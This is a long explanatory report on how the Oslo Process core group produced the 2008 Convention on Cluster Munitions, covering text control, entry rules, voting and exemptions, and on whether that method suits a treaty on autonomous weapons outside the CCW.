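# The Oslo Process core group as a model for a treaty on autonomous weapons

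## How cluster munitions left the Geneva talks in 2006

The Oslo Process was a series of negotiations in 2007 and 2008 that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans using, producing, stockpiling and transferring those weapons. Norway started it after years of inconclusive talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See joined Norway in a core group, the small set of states that plans a treaty process, hosts its meetings and drafts its texts.

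Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite this history because their own cause has stalled in the same forum. The CCW's parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and in November 2026 they again declined to open treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) urged states to move the subject to another forum and offered the Oslo Process as one of three models. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a campaign group's record of the 2026 Geneva talks, describes a draft clause that would let states keep prohibited autonomous weapons for training and developing countermeasures. The Chair said the clause came from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but other participants objected that the parallel did not hold because that convention is a legal instrument prohibiting a set of weapons.

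A cluster munition is a container, dropped from an aircraft or fired from the ground, that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives over a wide area. The convention's definition covers any conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, and includes the submunitions themselves. Riordan gives the two main humanitarian objections in *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a 2014 UN introductory note. The wide spread makes it hard to hit soldiers without hitting civilians nearby, and many submunitions fail to explode and lie in fields and villages for years.

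Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Critics object to handing life-and-death decisions to a machine and doubt that anyone could be held responsible for what it does.

### The CCW and its consensus practice

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty whose restrictions are in separate protocols. Each protocol covers one kind of weapon or hazard and binds only the states that accept it. To regulate a new weapon, the parties first agree on a mandate, a short text that sets out what a group of government experts will work on and whether it may negotiate. The parties decide what to work on next at a Review Conference, held about every five years.

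States in the Geneva talks make decisions by consensus. A 2005 UN legal opinion, quoted by Human Rights Watch, defines consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". A single state can therefore block a proposal by objecting. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the agenda of a five-day meeting on autonomous weapons. The delegates spent two days on procedure and the other three in informal sessions with no official standing.

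An objection can also work without open obstruction. Sponsors who expect an objection often weaken their text until nobody opposes it, leaving only a mandate for further talks. This happened with cluster munitions in 2006.

### The Ottawa precedent

Norway had seen states get round the problem once before. The CCW's First Review Conference, which ended in 1996, tightened the protocol on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October, 75 states that wanted a ban met in Ottawa, where Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Canada led this Ottawa Process with a core group that included Austria, Ireland, Mexico and Norway. To take full part in the final negotiations, a state had to sign a declaration committing it to conclude a treaty that year. The rules also allowed a two-thirds majority to change the text, though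 no vote was needed. Negotiators adopted the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo in September 1997, and 121 states signed it that December, but China, Russia and the United States did not join.

### Protocol V and the war in Lebanon

Governments first proposed banning cluster munitions in the 1970s, after the wars in Southeast Asia, but without success. NATO's use of them in Yugoslavia in 1999 revived the issue. In November 2003 the CCW's parties adopted Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, which commits states to clearing unexploded ordnance after a conflict. As the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012) notes, the protocol "did not restrict the development or use of cluster munitions".

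Technical discussion took up the next three years. Governments that wanted to keep the weapon argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient if armies obeyed them, and that better engineering would solve the problem, chiefly through self-destruct devices that would leave fewer duds. In March 2006 an Australian lawyer, Timothy McCormack, gave the CCW a report that came close to the first argument. It concluded that Protocol V and existing law were adequate, provided that states implemented them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) rejected that conclusion, and McCormack himself said that it was no excuse for inaction.

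The war between Israel and Hezbollah in July and August 2006 weakened both arguments. Israel fired about four million submunitions into Lebanon, according to UN figures in Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action's *Banning Cluster Munitions* (2009). The UN first estimated that up to a million had failed to explode, then lowered the estimate to hundreds of thousands. Hezbollah fired a smaller number into Israel. Borrie's history of the treaty, *Unacceptable Harm* (2009), counts 215 civilians killed or injured by leftover submunitions in southern Lebanon by September 2008. Many of the duds were M-85s with a self-destruct device, the model Britain had presented as the solution.

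Little of this came up in the CCW's formal session that August and September. The European Union's joint statement on explosive remnants did not mention Lebanon. Campaigners instead organised a lunchtime talk by Chris Clark, who ran the UN's mine clearance centre in southern Lebanon. He showed delegates pictures of submunitions in homes, trees and village centres. Borrie reports that as Clark's findings reached capitals, officials who had favoured technical improvements began to see that these would not be enough. Riordan thinks the war by itself changed many governments' minds.

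Norway had decided to act on cluster munitions before the 2006 war in Lebanon. The coalition that took office in Oslo in late 2005 had promised international action on them, and Norway suspended its own use of them in June 2006, a month before the fighting began.

### The Third Review Conference

At the end of the August–September session, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden proposed that the coming Review Conference open negotiations. Their one-sentence paper, CCW/CONF.III/WP.1, would have set up a group of experts, open to all parties, to negotiate a binding agreement on the harm that cluster munitions do to civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument* (2006), a reprint of the paper, lists twenty more states that formally supported it, including Germany, Italy, Switzerland and Peru.

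Norway is on neither list, although it wanted a treaty more than most states did. Borrie explains that Norway had already stated its goal publicly and did not want to become locked into a CCW process.

The conference met in Geneva from 7 to 17 November 2006. Israel, Russia and the United States opposed any mandate specific to cluster munitions. On 15 November Britain put forward a weaker text, worked out with those three and with China, France, India and Pakistan. It provided for one more meeting of experts, who would "consider further" how existing law applied to weapons that leave explosive remnants, "with particular focus on cluster munitions". The European Union, which included Britain and France, offered a somewhat stronger text the same day, but it did not promise negotiations either, and few delegations defended it. The American delegation said it could accept the British wording as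 long as nobody changed it further. Canada and Mexico tried to amend the British text and failed, and the conference adopted it with one paragraph removed.

Because the talks required consensus, the treaty's supporters could also veto an outcome. Over lunch at the New Zealand ambassador's residence in the first week, several of them discussed whether to block any outcome that lacked a mandate on cluster munitions. None did, but Mexico dissociated itself from the result on the record.

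The mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions had 26 declared supporters among about a hundred parties, so it might well have failed even if the CCW had decided by vote rather than by consensus. Support for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons appears to be wider. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2022 that the vast majority of CCW parties wanted one.

On the last day, Sweden read out a declaration by 25 states calling for an agreement to prohibit cluster munitions that pose serious humanitarian hazards. All seven future members of the core group had signed it. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced a conference in Oslo to begin work on a ban, and his ambassador, Steffen Kongstad, repeated the announcement in the closing session in Geneva. One account by Borrie puts Støre's statement one day before the close, but *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie 2008) dates it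 to 17 November, the last day, as do Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action. Norway later used the declaration's list of signatories as a starting point for its invitations.

The American head of delegation called the move unhealthy for the CCW. His British counterpart later complained that his team had built a coalition in under five days, on a subject that had been stuck for years, only to have "the rug pulled from beneath us". The British had some reason for this complaint, since Norway had been preparing to leave for months, and campaigners had decided by the spring that anything short of a negotiating mandate would count as failure. But Britain's text was very close to the discussion mandates the CCW had been renewing since 2004, which had led to no new rules.

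Borrie took part in this dispute himself. He is a former New Zealand diplomat who worked at the UN's disarmament research institute, and Norway paid for his book. In March 2006 he told officials at a meeting in London that a mandate only for discussion would be "disastrous", because it would tie them up in the CCW for years and let critics accuse any outside initiative of undermining it. Other sources confirm his outline of events, but he had argued against a compromise like the British one before it was made, and his verdict on it should be read with that in mind.

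### The seven members

The core group grew out of informal lunches in Geneva, where from late 2005 Kongstad met delegations interested in stronger rules, usually those of Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland. According to Borrie, Kongstad had learned from the Ottawa Process that he would need strong partner governments and a campaign able to apply political pressure. After the November announcement, he asked some of the same diplomats to help run the Oslo conference. Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action describe the core group as a small voluntary group that supplied leadership and resources.

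Four of the seven appear in Human Rights Watch's list of the Ottawa core group, and five had sponsored the mandate proposal.

| Member | Listed in the Ottawa core group | Mandate proposal, 2006 | Oslo Process meeting hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Yes | Did not sign | Oslo, February 2007 |
| Austria | Yes | Sponsor | Vienna, December 2007 |
| Ireland | Yes | Sponsor | Dublin, May 2008 |
| Mexico | Yes | Sponsor | Mexico City (regional), April 2008 |
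| New Zealand | No | Sponsor | Wellington, February 2008 |
| Peru | No | Supporter | Lima, May 2007 |
| Holy See | No | Sponsor | None |

Norway provided most of the money and, at the start, took most of the political risk. It paid for research on the effects of cluster munitions, for a campaigner's post at the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, and for poorer states to attend meetings. It also owned the weapons itself and belonged to NATO, so its allies could not easily dismiss it as a country with nothing to lose.

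Pablo Macedo of Mexico and Don MacKay of New Zealand were experienced chairmen. New Zealand also had soldiers clearing ordnance in Lebanon, and its minister Phil Goff held both the defence and disarmament portfolios, so it avoided the usual quarrel between the two departments. Austria's ambassador, Wolfgang Petritsch, was good at steering a debate from the floor. Ireland had a lawyer who specialised in the laws of war and an army officer who knew the weapons and the CCW.

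Borrie calls Peru a "mildly unknown quantity". Its clearest contribution was agreeing to host the second conference, which the Irish did not think they could organise at a few months' notice. This may have secured Peru's place in the core group, but that is only a reasonable guess.

The Holy See was the last to join the core group, in the spring of 2007, and some other delegations doubted at first that it would be useful. They changed their minds because of its lobbying power and its network of diplomats, especially in developing countries. Its moral standing presumably helped as well, though Borrie bases his explanation on the network. In October 2008, Ireland introduced a UN resolution on the new *Convention on Cluster Munitions* on behalf of six "members of the Core Group". The Holy See was not among them, probably because it is an observer at the UN and not a member state.

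Sweden, Switzerland and Belgium, which had regularly attended the lunches, dropped out. Sweden and Switzerland hoped to keep their own cluster munitions, arguing that few of them failed to explode. The Swedish election of September 2006 had also brought in a government less interested in leading. Belgium had passed the world's first national ban in February 2006, but its diplomats showed little interest in leading the effort for an international one.

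The documents suggest that these seven came together because they had called publicly for a binding agreement, their diplomats knew and trusted one another, and they were willing to do the work. Human Rights Watch later praised the group's geographical diversity, and a core with members in Europe, Latin America and the Pacific had wider reach than a European one. It is unclear whether Norway chose its partners with that in mind. Borrie's account gives more weight to individual diplomats and to which governments were prepared to stay.

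## How the core group produced the treaty, 2007 to 2008

Norway invited only some governments to the first conference, in Oslo in February 2007. It wanted enough states to start a process, and it particularly wanted Britain. Støre, quoted by Borrie, said that Britain's participation made it harder for others to call the project anti-NATO. Britain accepted, but its foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, wrote that Britain did not want to create a "parallel track" to the CCW, and underlined "not" and "parallel" in ink.

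Forty-six of the 49 states at the Oslo conference endorsed the Oslo Declaration; Japan, Poland and Romania did not. The declaration committed its supporters to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 that would ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians" and provide for clearing land and caring for survivors. According to Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action, the declaration was intentionally ambiguous about whether the ban would cover all cluster munitions or only some. Mexico, which wanted a total ban, could therefore endorse it alongside Britain and Germany, which hoped to keep some of their weapons.

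Four more conferences and a signing ceremony followed. The figures below come from the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law. The Lima and Vienna figures count participating states, and the others count states that endorsed, adopted or signed a document.

| Meeting | Dates | States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 22–23 February 2007 | 46 | Declaration with an end-2008 deadline |
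| Lima | 23–25 May 2007 | 67 | Discussion of a first draft |
| Vienna | 5–7 December 2007 | 138 | Discussion of a revised draft |
| Wellington | 18–22 February 2008 | 82 | Declaration sending the draft to Dublin |
| Dublin | 19–30 May 2008 | 107 | Adoption of the convention |
| Oslo | 3–4 December 2008 | 94 | Signature |

Most of the states at the Oslo meeting were developed countries that belonged to the CCW. Another 27 states, many of them African, joined at Lima. In October 2007, Serbia and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) held a conference in Belgrade for countries where people were living with unexploded submunitions, and 22 of them attended. In April 2008, 40 African states endorsed the process at a meeting in Livingstone, Zambia. As Borrie observes, these governments generally cared more about what the weapons did to people than about their military usefulness, and some were not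 CCW members. Each round of recruitment therefore made it harder to win support for exemptions.

### Control of the text

The core group wrote every draft itself. It circulated a text before Lima, then revised it for Vienna and again for Wellington, adding other delegations' proposals based on its own assessment of where opinion lay. The usual UN method is a rolling text, in which each disputed phrase stays in square brackets beside the alternatives until somebody concedes. In January 2008 the CCW's experts were working that way on a definition of cluster munitions. Their one-page draft had 40 square brackets and more than 50 possible permutations.

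Brackets let a small minority keep its wording in a draft treaty without winning support for it. If the draft has no brackets, a state that wants a change has to persuade others.

This became a serious quarrel at Wellington. A loose group of states, mostly allies of the United States, had begun to call itself "like-minded". Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Japan and Britain were its most active members there and pushed hard to get their amendments into the draft. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who chaired the meeting, refused. He said the text would be negotiated in Dublin, and he put all the amendments into a separate compendium.

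The like-minded states then disputed the compendium's status. The draft rules for Dublin made the core group's text the "basic proposal" and ranked the amendments below it. These states said that nobody had formally agreed to that text, so it deserved no higher standing than their own proposals. They had a point, since the core group alone had decided what went into it. MacKay answered that the draft had come out of several rounds of open discussion, and many delegations backed him. Equal standing would also have had the same effect as restoring the brackets. The Wellington Declaration forwarded the draft as the basic proposal, "together with other relevant proposals". Several of the like-minded states endorsed the declaration while insisting that the draft and the compendium were equal, but the question never came up in Dublin.

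### Control of entry and decisions

Only states that had endorsed the Wellington Declaration could negotiate in Dublin, a rule modelled on the Ottawa Process. Twenty other states attended as observers. The rule kept governments that wanted no treaty away from the drafting, but it did not guarantee agreement on what the treaty should ban. The declaration repeated the phrase about unacceptable harm, so a state could endorse it and still believe its own weapons were acceptable. By the end of the first week in Dublin, 119 states had endorsed it, including most of those that wanted exemptions.

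The rules of procedure also allowed voting. If delegates could not agree, a state needed a two-thirds majority to change the draft, and the conference president could put the whole treaty to a vote. He never had to, but the rule still affected the bargaining because every delegation could foresee that a breakdown in Dublin would lead to a vote on the core group's draft. Under the CCW's consensus practice, a breakdown means no treaty, so a state content with that outcome can reject every offer.

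If all 107 participants had voted, an amendment would have needed 72 votes to pass, and 36 votes against the treaty could have defeated it. Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action list 14 supporters of the like-minded group. Fourteen votes would not have been enough to pass the group's exemptions or block the treaty, so it did better to look for wording that the majority would tolerate.

The majority also had a reason to compromise. It could adopt a treaty by vote, but outvoted states could still refuse to sign, and several of the like-minded states owned large stocks of cluster munitions. Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, the Irish ambassador who presided in Dublin, said on the first day that he hoped for consensus and added that "we will adopt a Convention by the end of next week".

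In November 2007 the CCW's parties, with American support, agreed to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions and set aside seven weeks for it in 2008. Borrie thinks the like-minded states wanted this partly as a fallback, in case the Oslo ban turned out to be too strong for them. By the time they reached Dublin, the fallback was of little use, because at the CCW's April session the United States was still reviewing its policy, and China and Russia were no more open to new rules than before.

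### Campaigners, survivors and the M85 study

Outside organisations took part in the negotiations. The Cluster Munition Coalition, founded in 2003 as an umbrella for campaign groups, sent 284 people from 61 countries to Dublin. Human Rights Watch writes that the coalition had nearly the same status as a government, except that it could not formally propose wording or adopt the treaty. A few specialists spoke for it in the conference rooms, each on a particular article, while the other campaigners lobbied delegations and the press.

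That delegation included more than a dozen survivors of cluster munitions and landmines. Some had started working together at the Belgrade conference, where people injured in Albania, Lebanon, Serbia and Tajikistan formed the Ban Advocates. Borrie credits them with reminding delegates throughout of their humanitarian responsibilities. Their effect on the text is hard to measure, and the fullest praise for the campaign comes from Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action, whose representatives co-chaired it. Richard Kidd, a US State Department official, complained in April 2008 that campaigners had heckled delegations in plenary, using money from one participating state to attack the positions of others. He presumably meant Norway, which financed some of the campaigning.

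The ICRC supplied legal comments on the drafts and had considerable authority. In Vienna, Britain, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland cited its criticism of "inaccurate and unreliable" submunitions to argue that accurate and reliable ones should be legal. The ICRC told the conference that these states had misread it, and that it had been describing what was wrong with nearly all existing cluster munitions, not offering a test for exemptions. The work of UN agencies was more practical. UNDP helped to run the Norwegian fund that paid for poorer states to attend, and in Dublin it organised lunchtime briefings with interpretation for delegates who could not follow the informal talks in English.

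The most useful evidence came from a study of the M85, the self-destructing submunition that had left many duds in Lebanon. Several of the like-minded states owned it or something similar, and its defenders said that 99 percent of M85s exploded as intended. Norwegian People's Aid, a campaign and mine clearance organisation, tested that claim with Norway's defence research establishment and Colin King, a British bomb disposal expert. They compared the Norwegian government's test data with ground surveys in southern Lebanon. *Cluster Munitions*, a chapter of an online course from Nonproliferation eLearning, puts the failure rate they found at close to 10 percent.

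King and his co-authors presented the study in Vienna in December 2007. It discredited one model, but it also had a wider implication. If a device that did well in tests failed this often in a war, then a treaty could not safely rely on a reliability percentage, since the percentage would come from the same sort of tests. In a note for the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law, Riordan attributes some of the gap between test and combat results to soldiers firing in haste and submunitions catching in foliage or landing on soft soil. Two of the three bodies behind the study were Norwegian, and Norway was leading the process, but the like-minded states did not produce field evidence that changed the result. Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action say the study set the standard of proof for later arguments about exemptions.

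### The states that wanted exemptions

The core group's first draft, for the Lima conference, banned cluster munitions but exempted those whose submunitions detect and attack individual targets. Some states asked for more exemptions, including for any submunition with a self-destruct device or a sufficiently low failure rate. For the Vienna conference, the core group removed its own exemption. It also dropped the words "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians" from the definition, which then covered every cluster munition, and left three blank spaces for exceptions. A government that wanted an exception now had to show why its weapon did not cause such harm.

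In Vienna, delegates filled two of the spaces with uncontroversial items such as flares, smoke and chaff (material that aircraft release to confuse radar). That left one space, paragraph 2(c), for everything else.

Many states, most of them developing countries, wanted the list of exclusions from the ban to stay empty. Core group diplomats nicknamed them the "teetotallers", and Costa Rica, Indonesia and Lebanon were prominent among them. The core group was also divided. Austria and Mexico sided with the teetotallers, while Norway said at Wellington that it had never argued for banning every munition with more than one submunition.

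MacKay took charge of the definition in Dublin. He insisted on open meetings, with campaigners, the ICRC and UN staff present, and went through the proposed exemptions one at a time, asking what each weapon would do to civilians. He often asked King for a technical opinion. Borrie writes that many people in the room saw most of the proposed criteria as pretexts for delegations to keep the weapons in their stockpiles. By the first Thursday MacKay had a text with four conditions. Norway proposed a fifth, on weight, which was added in the second week.

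Under the final Article 2(2)(c), a munition escapes the ban only if it meets all five conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, which makes a dud inoperable, for instance when its battery runs out.

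France's Ogre artillery shell shows how strict the treaty's exemption is. The shell held 63 submunitions of 244 grams each, which was too many and too light to qualify. Their self-destruct device would have exempted the shell under some of the earlier proposals. According to Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action, the only existing weapons thought to qualify were the American SADARM, Germany's SMArt-155, and BONUS, which Sweden produced with France. The last two carry two submunitions each and use sensors to find armoured vehicles. The CBU-97, an American sensor-guided bomb, did not qualify.

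The conditions for exemption have a humanitarian reason, since a shell with two guided submunitions does not scatter explosives over a village. They also exempted advanced weapons made by three of the states that the core group wanted to sign the treaty. The states that had wanted a ban without exemptions accepted this reluctantly, and some of them were still struggling to understand the weight rule on the last day of negotiations.

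### Article 21 and Britain's reversal

The other dispute was about fighting alongside the United States, which had stayed away from the talks. The draft prohibited parties from helping anyone do what the treaty banned, and American allies feared that their soldiers could face prosecution if a partner used cluster munitions in a joint operation. The United States encouraged this fear. On 21 May, Stephen Mull, a senior State Department official, claimed that the treaty would in effect stop American warships from joining disaster relief, because most US units had the weapons in their inventory. Borrie reports that delegates who noticed the remark, including some from NATO countries, were puzzled by it.

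O'Ceallaigh gave this problem to the Swiss ambassador, Christine Schraner Burgener. MacKay had kept his meetings open, but she limited hers to fewer than 20 delegations, reasoning that only a few states were directly concerned. The result was Article 21, which lets parties take part in military operations with states outside the treaty that "might engage in activities prohibited to a State Party". In return, parties must tell those allies about their own obligations, encourage them to join and try to discourage them from using cluster munitions. As Riordan reads it, a party does not break the treaty if an ally uses cluster munitions to help it and the party has no control over the ally's choice of weapons, but the party may not ask the ally to do what it cannot do itself. The Cluster Munition Coalition thought the article left the ban on assistance unclear and had been written for political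 reasons.

Britain also asked for a clause allowing a party to "host" states that engaged in prohibited activities. The United States ran military bases on British territory, including Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, and Britain was legally responsible for them. If cluster munitions were stored at these bases, Britain might be in breach as soon as it joined the treaty. The clause got into the Swiss draft at the end of the first week, but many delegations saw it as a way to evade the whole treaty, and by early in the second week it had no chance of being adopted.

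Britain was also defending its own weapons, above all the M73, a submunition rocket fired from Apache helicopters. It was losing that argument at home too. On 19 May nine retired commanders, including Field Marshal Lord Bramall, called in *The Times* for Britain to give up its stocks. On the evening of 27 May, British negotiators accepted a version of Article 21 that did not mention hosting. *The Guardian* reported the same night that ministers had overruled the military and would scrap the entire arsenal. The next day Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would support a ban on all cluster bombs, including those in service.

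Nonproliferation eLearning explains such reversals by what the political scientist Margarita Petrova calls "rhetorical entrapment". Britain, France and the Netherlands had agreed in 2007 that the question was which weapons caused unacceptable harm to civilians. From then on they had to defend their weapons as humane, and when the evidence went against them, they could not argue that the weapons were militarily useful without contradicting themselves in public. This fits Britain's retreat on the M85 well. But Britain gave up its weapons within hours of settling Article 21, after days of hostile press coverage, so a bargain and domestic politics probably mattered too. Entrapment also does not explain why Japan signed the treaty after refusing to endorse the Oslo Declaration, or why Finland stayed out after campaigning with the like-minded group.

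### The final package

On the morning of 28 May, O'Ceallaigh issued a complete text and asked delegations to seek their capitals' approval for it unchanged. The like-minded states had obtained Article 21 and the narrow exemption for sensor-guided weapons. Governments could also keep a small number of cluster munitions for training and for developing countermeasures, and could ask for more than the eight years allowed for destroying stockpiles. The core group had refused exemptions based on self-destruct devices, reliability rates or direct fire from helicopters. It had also refused the hosting clause and a transition period, which would have let states keep using banned weapons for some years after joining.

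O'Ceallaigh feared that any further change would unravel the deal. When the Cluster Munition Coalition asked him that afternoon for stronger language on assistance, Canada objected and he refused. He made one exception, for Lebanon, which would not accept the text unless it "strongly" encouraged states that had used cluster munitions in the past to help clear them. Britain had opposed the word but agreed to it in two minutes. After Zambia had endorsed the package for the African states and warned against reopening it, O'Ceallaigh inserted the word from the podium as a "correction". Seventy-one states spoke in favour and none said it could not adopt the text. The conference adopted the convention by acclamation on 30 May.

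The organisers then had six months to collect signatures. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Documents from the process on Cluster Munitions* lists five regional meetings in that period, in Bulgaria, Uganda, Laos, Ecuador and Lebanon. Ninety-four states signed in Oslo on 3 and 4 December 2008, within the deadline set there 22 months earlier. The treaty needed 30 ratifications to enter into force, which it did on 1 August 2010. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, all users or producers of cluster munitions, took no part in the negotiations and did not join.

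## The Oslo method as a template after 2008, and the objections to it

The largest producers of cluster munitions stayed out of the Oslo Process but kept negotiating a weaker agreement in the CCW. Those talks made little progress until 2010, according to *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, a briefing by the campaign group Article 36. A new Chair, Jesus Domingo of the Philippines, then proposed banning some of the munitions produced before 1980. His draft protocol went to the CCW's Fourth Review Conference in Geneva in November 2011, where several members of the Oslo core group helped defeat it.

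### The failed protocol of 2011

The final draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1 January 1980 and restricted newer ones. For 12 years after ratifying, a state could have kept using newer models that failed the safety requirements. Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails* reports that China, India, Israel, Russia and South Korea gave the draft at least tacit support. Phillip Spector, who led the American delegation, said the 1980 rule alone would prohibit more than two million weapons in the US stockpile. An unnamed diplomat from a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions replied that this ban would help civilians only if somebody intended to use such old weapons, which the diplomat doubted.

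The core group was divided. In July 2011 Austria, Mexico and Norway submitted an alternative draft with fewer binding obligations and no definition of a cluster munition, arguing that only a vague text could accommodate both camps. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian foreign ministry's director of arms control, said the official draft would have the convention's parties give a "seal of approval for continued use". Ireland was more open to the official draft. According to the Irish parliamentary record, Oireachtas (2012), the government saw value in binding rules for states that were not ready to join the convention, provided the two agreements were compatible.

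The United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011) covers the conference's last afternoon. Spector offered late amendments, including one that removed the word "use" from several articles so that the protocol would not seem to authorise use. After a break, Costa Rica spoke for 50 states, including Austria, the Holy See, Mexico and Norway, and said that the text did not have consensus. The conference president asked whether any party opposed adoption. The delegate from Honduras said the question surprised him, since 50 countries had just opposed it. The conference then dropped the protocol. Ireland, New Zealand and Peru had not joined the statement, though New Zealand said it understood the objectors' reasons.

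Four members of the core group had therefore used the consensus rule to block a text, the same practice they had left the CCW to escape. Poland complained of obstruction by 50 states, which were not even a majority. Israel said that some of these states did not belong to the CCW or had never attended the expert meetings. The complaints had some basis, but the objectors now had their own ban to protect and thought a weaker rule would undercut it.

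France belonged to the convention and also wanted the protocol. Its ambassador, Eric Danon, argued that a limit on emissions does not legitimise pollution up to that limit, and that a treaty so easily weakened could not be worth much. He called the outcome a "gamble" that the convention would be enough to restrain the use of cluster munitions worldwide.

### The nuclear ban treaty

Austria, Ireland and Mexico next applied the method to nuclear weapons, this time through the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In preparation, Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. In 2016 Ireland put forward a resolution to open negotiations, together with what its Department of Foreign Affairs calls "five key partners" (Austria, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa). The resolution received 123 votes in favour in the First Committee,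 the Assembly's disarmament committee (the figure Human Rights Watch gives). It later passed in the full Assembly by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions, according to NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear risks.

The same six countries formed the core group for the negotiations, which took about four weeks in two sessions in 2017. In July, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, one abstained, and the Netherlands voted against. Under a consensus rule, the Dutch vote would have been enough to block the treaty. The two-thirds rule had been available but not used in Oslo in 1997 and in Dublin in 2008, but the nuclear treaty depended on it.

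The General Assembly gave the nuclear treaty talks an official UN mandate and opened them to every member state, without the entry declaration that the Ottawa and Oslo organisers had required. Campaigners had less access than in Dublin because the final drafting took place in closed meetings. Norway was no longer in the core group and has not joined the treaty.

Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*, a Japanese newsletter, counted 75 parties to the nuclear weapons ban treaty and 25 other signatories in September 2026, compared with 68 and 26 in October 2022. By December the total had reached 101, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026), but it included none of the nine nuclear-armed states or the allies under American nuclear protection. The treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances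 victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that governments at the conference agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a less encouraging precedent for campaigners than the cluster munitions treaty. Britain, France and Germany agreed through the Oslo Process to give up cluster munitions they owned, but no state has yet given up a nuclear weapon because of the nuclear treaty.

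### Human Rights Watch's case for leaving the CCW

In November 2022 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic used the treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons to argue that negotiations on autonomous weapons should move out of the CCW. They proposed a ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, a ban on systems that target people, and rules to preserve human control over the rest. They considered either a standalone process or the General Assembly a suitable forum if the negotiations had a common purpose, voting, a deadline and wide participation.

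The argument from common purpose is that governments cannot usefully draft rules together while some of them oppose having rules at all. An opening declaration or an Assembly resolution settles at the start whether there should be rules. Governments that disagree can stay away and join later.

Voting prevents a single state from stopping the work. Human Rights Watch adds that a strong state can block consensus without much hesitation, while a weak one has to worry about offending its allies. Many small states did block a text that the United States wanted in 2011, but they did so as a group of 50.

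Deadlines matter because delay suits the states developing the weapons. The three treaties took between seven and 15 months from launch to adoption, while the CCW's talks on autonomous weapons had no deadline when Human Rights Watch wrote. Human Rights Watch also contrasted the role of campaigners in those treaties with their treatment at a Geneva meeting in July 2022, where Russia and India tried to stop non-governmental organisations from commenting on a draft report.

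The demand for wide participation conflicts to some extent with the demand for a common purpose. A process that admits only states committed to a treaty will include many small countries that carry little weight in the CCW but exclude some of the countries whose weapons the treaty would cover.

Human Rights Watch expected governments to question the legitimacy of a treaty made outside the UN. It replied that UN agencies had helped with both standalone treaties and that the UN secretary-general is their depositary, the official who keeps the treaty and receives ratifications. It also noted that the Convention on Cluster Munitions had 110 parties (now 112), not far short of the CCW's 126. To the objection that leaving the CCW would be bad faith, it answered that the CCW's 2019 guiding principles call the forum "an appropriate framework", which does not rule out others.

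The absence of the major military powers is a more serious objection. Human Rights Watch replied that more than half of the countries stockpiling cluster munitions, and two-thirds of the producers and users, had participated in the Oslo Process. But these figures count a small arsenal the same as Russia's, and they include countries that took part in the talks but never joined the treaty, such as Finland. In 2011 India said that the states the CCW protocol would have affected held more than 85 percent of the world's cluster munitions, and France said the protocol would cover four to five times as many weapons as the convention. Both governments were defending the protocol, but their similar estimates suggest that most of the weapons belonged to countries outside the convention.

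Defenders of the CCW point to its membership. Cuba, which was no ally of the United States in these debates, told the 2011 conference that the CCW was the right place to negotiate on cluster munitions because it brought together producers, users and the main interested parties. Defenders can also cite the protocol against blinding laser weapons, which CCW members adopted in 1995, before those weapons had come into use. But the CCW failed to agree on a rule on cluster munitions in 2006 and again in 2011, even though the producers took part. After the second failure, even France asked whether the CCW could make law on that subject.

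Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, questions in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* whether a treaty should be the measure of success. He writes that some governments see political declarations or guidance on existing law as steps towards later rules, and that "something might be better than nothing". Human Rights Watch thinks voluntary standards would legitimise any autonomous weapon that met them. France and Austria had disagreed about the cluster munitions protocol for much the same reasons.

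### How autonomous weapons differ from cluster munitions

Other objections concern the weapon more than the forum. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They concluded that the campaign was unlikely to succeed because it had modelled its strategy on earlier victories instead of fitting it to this issue. They recommended changes to the choice of forum, the substance of the campaign's case and the design of the rules, but did not argue against regulation.

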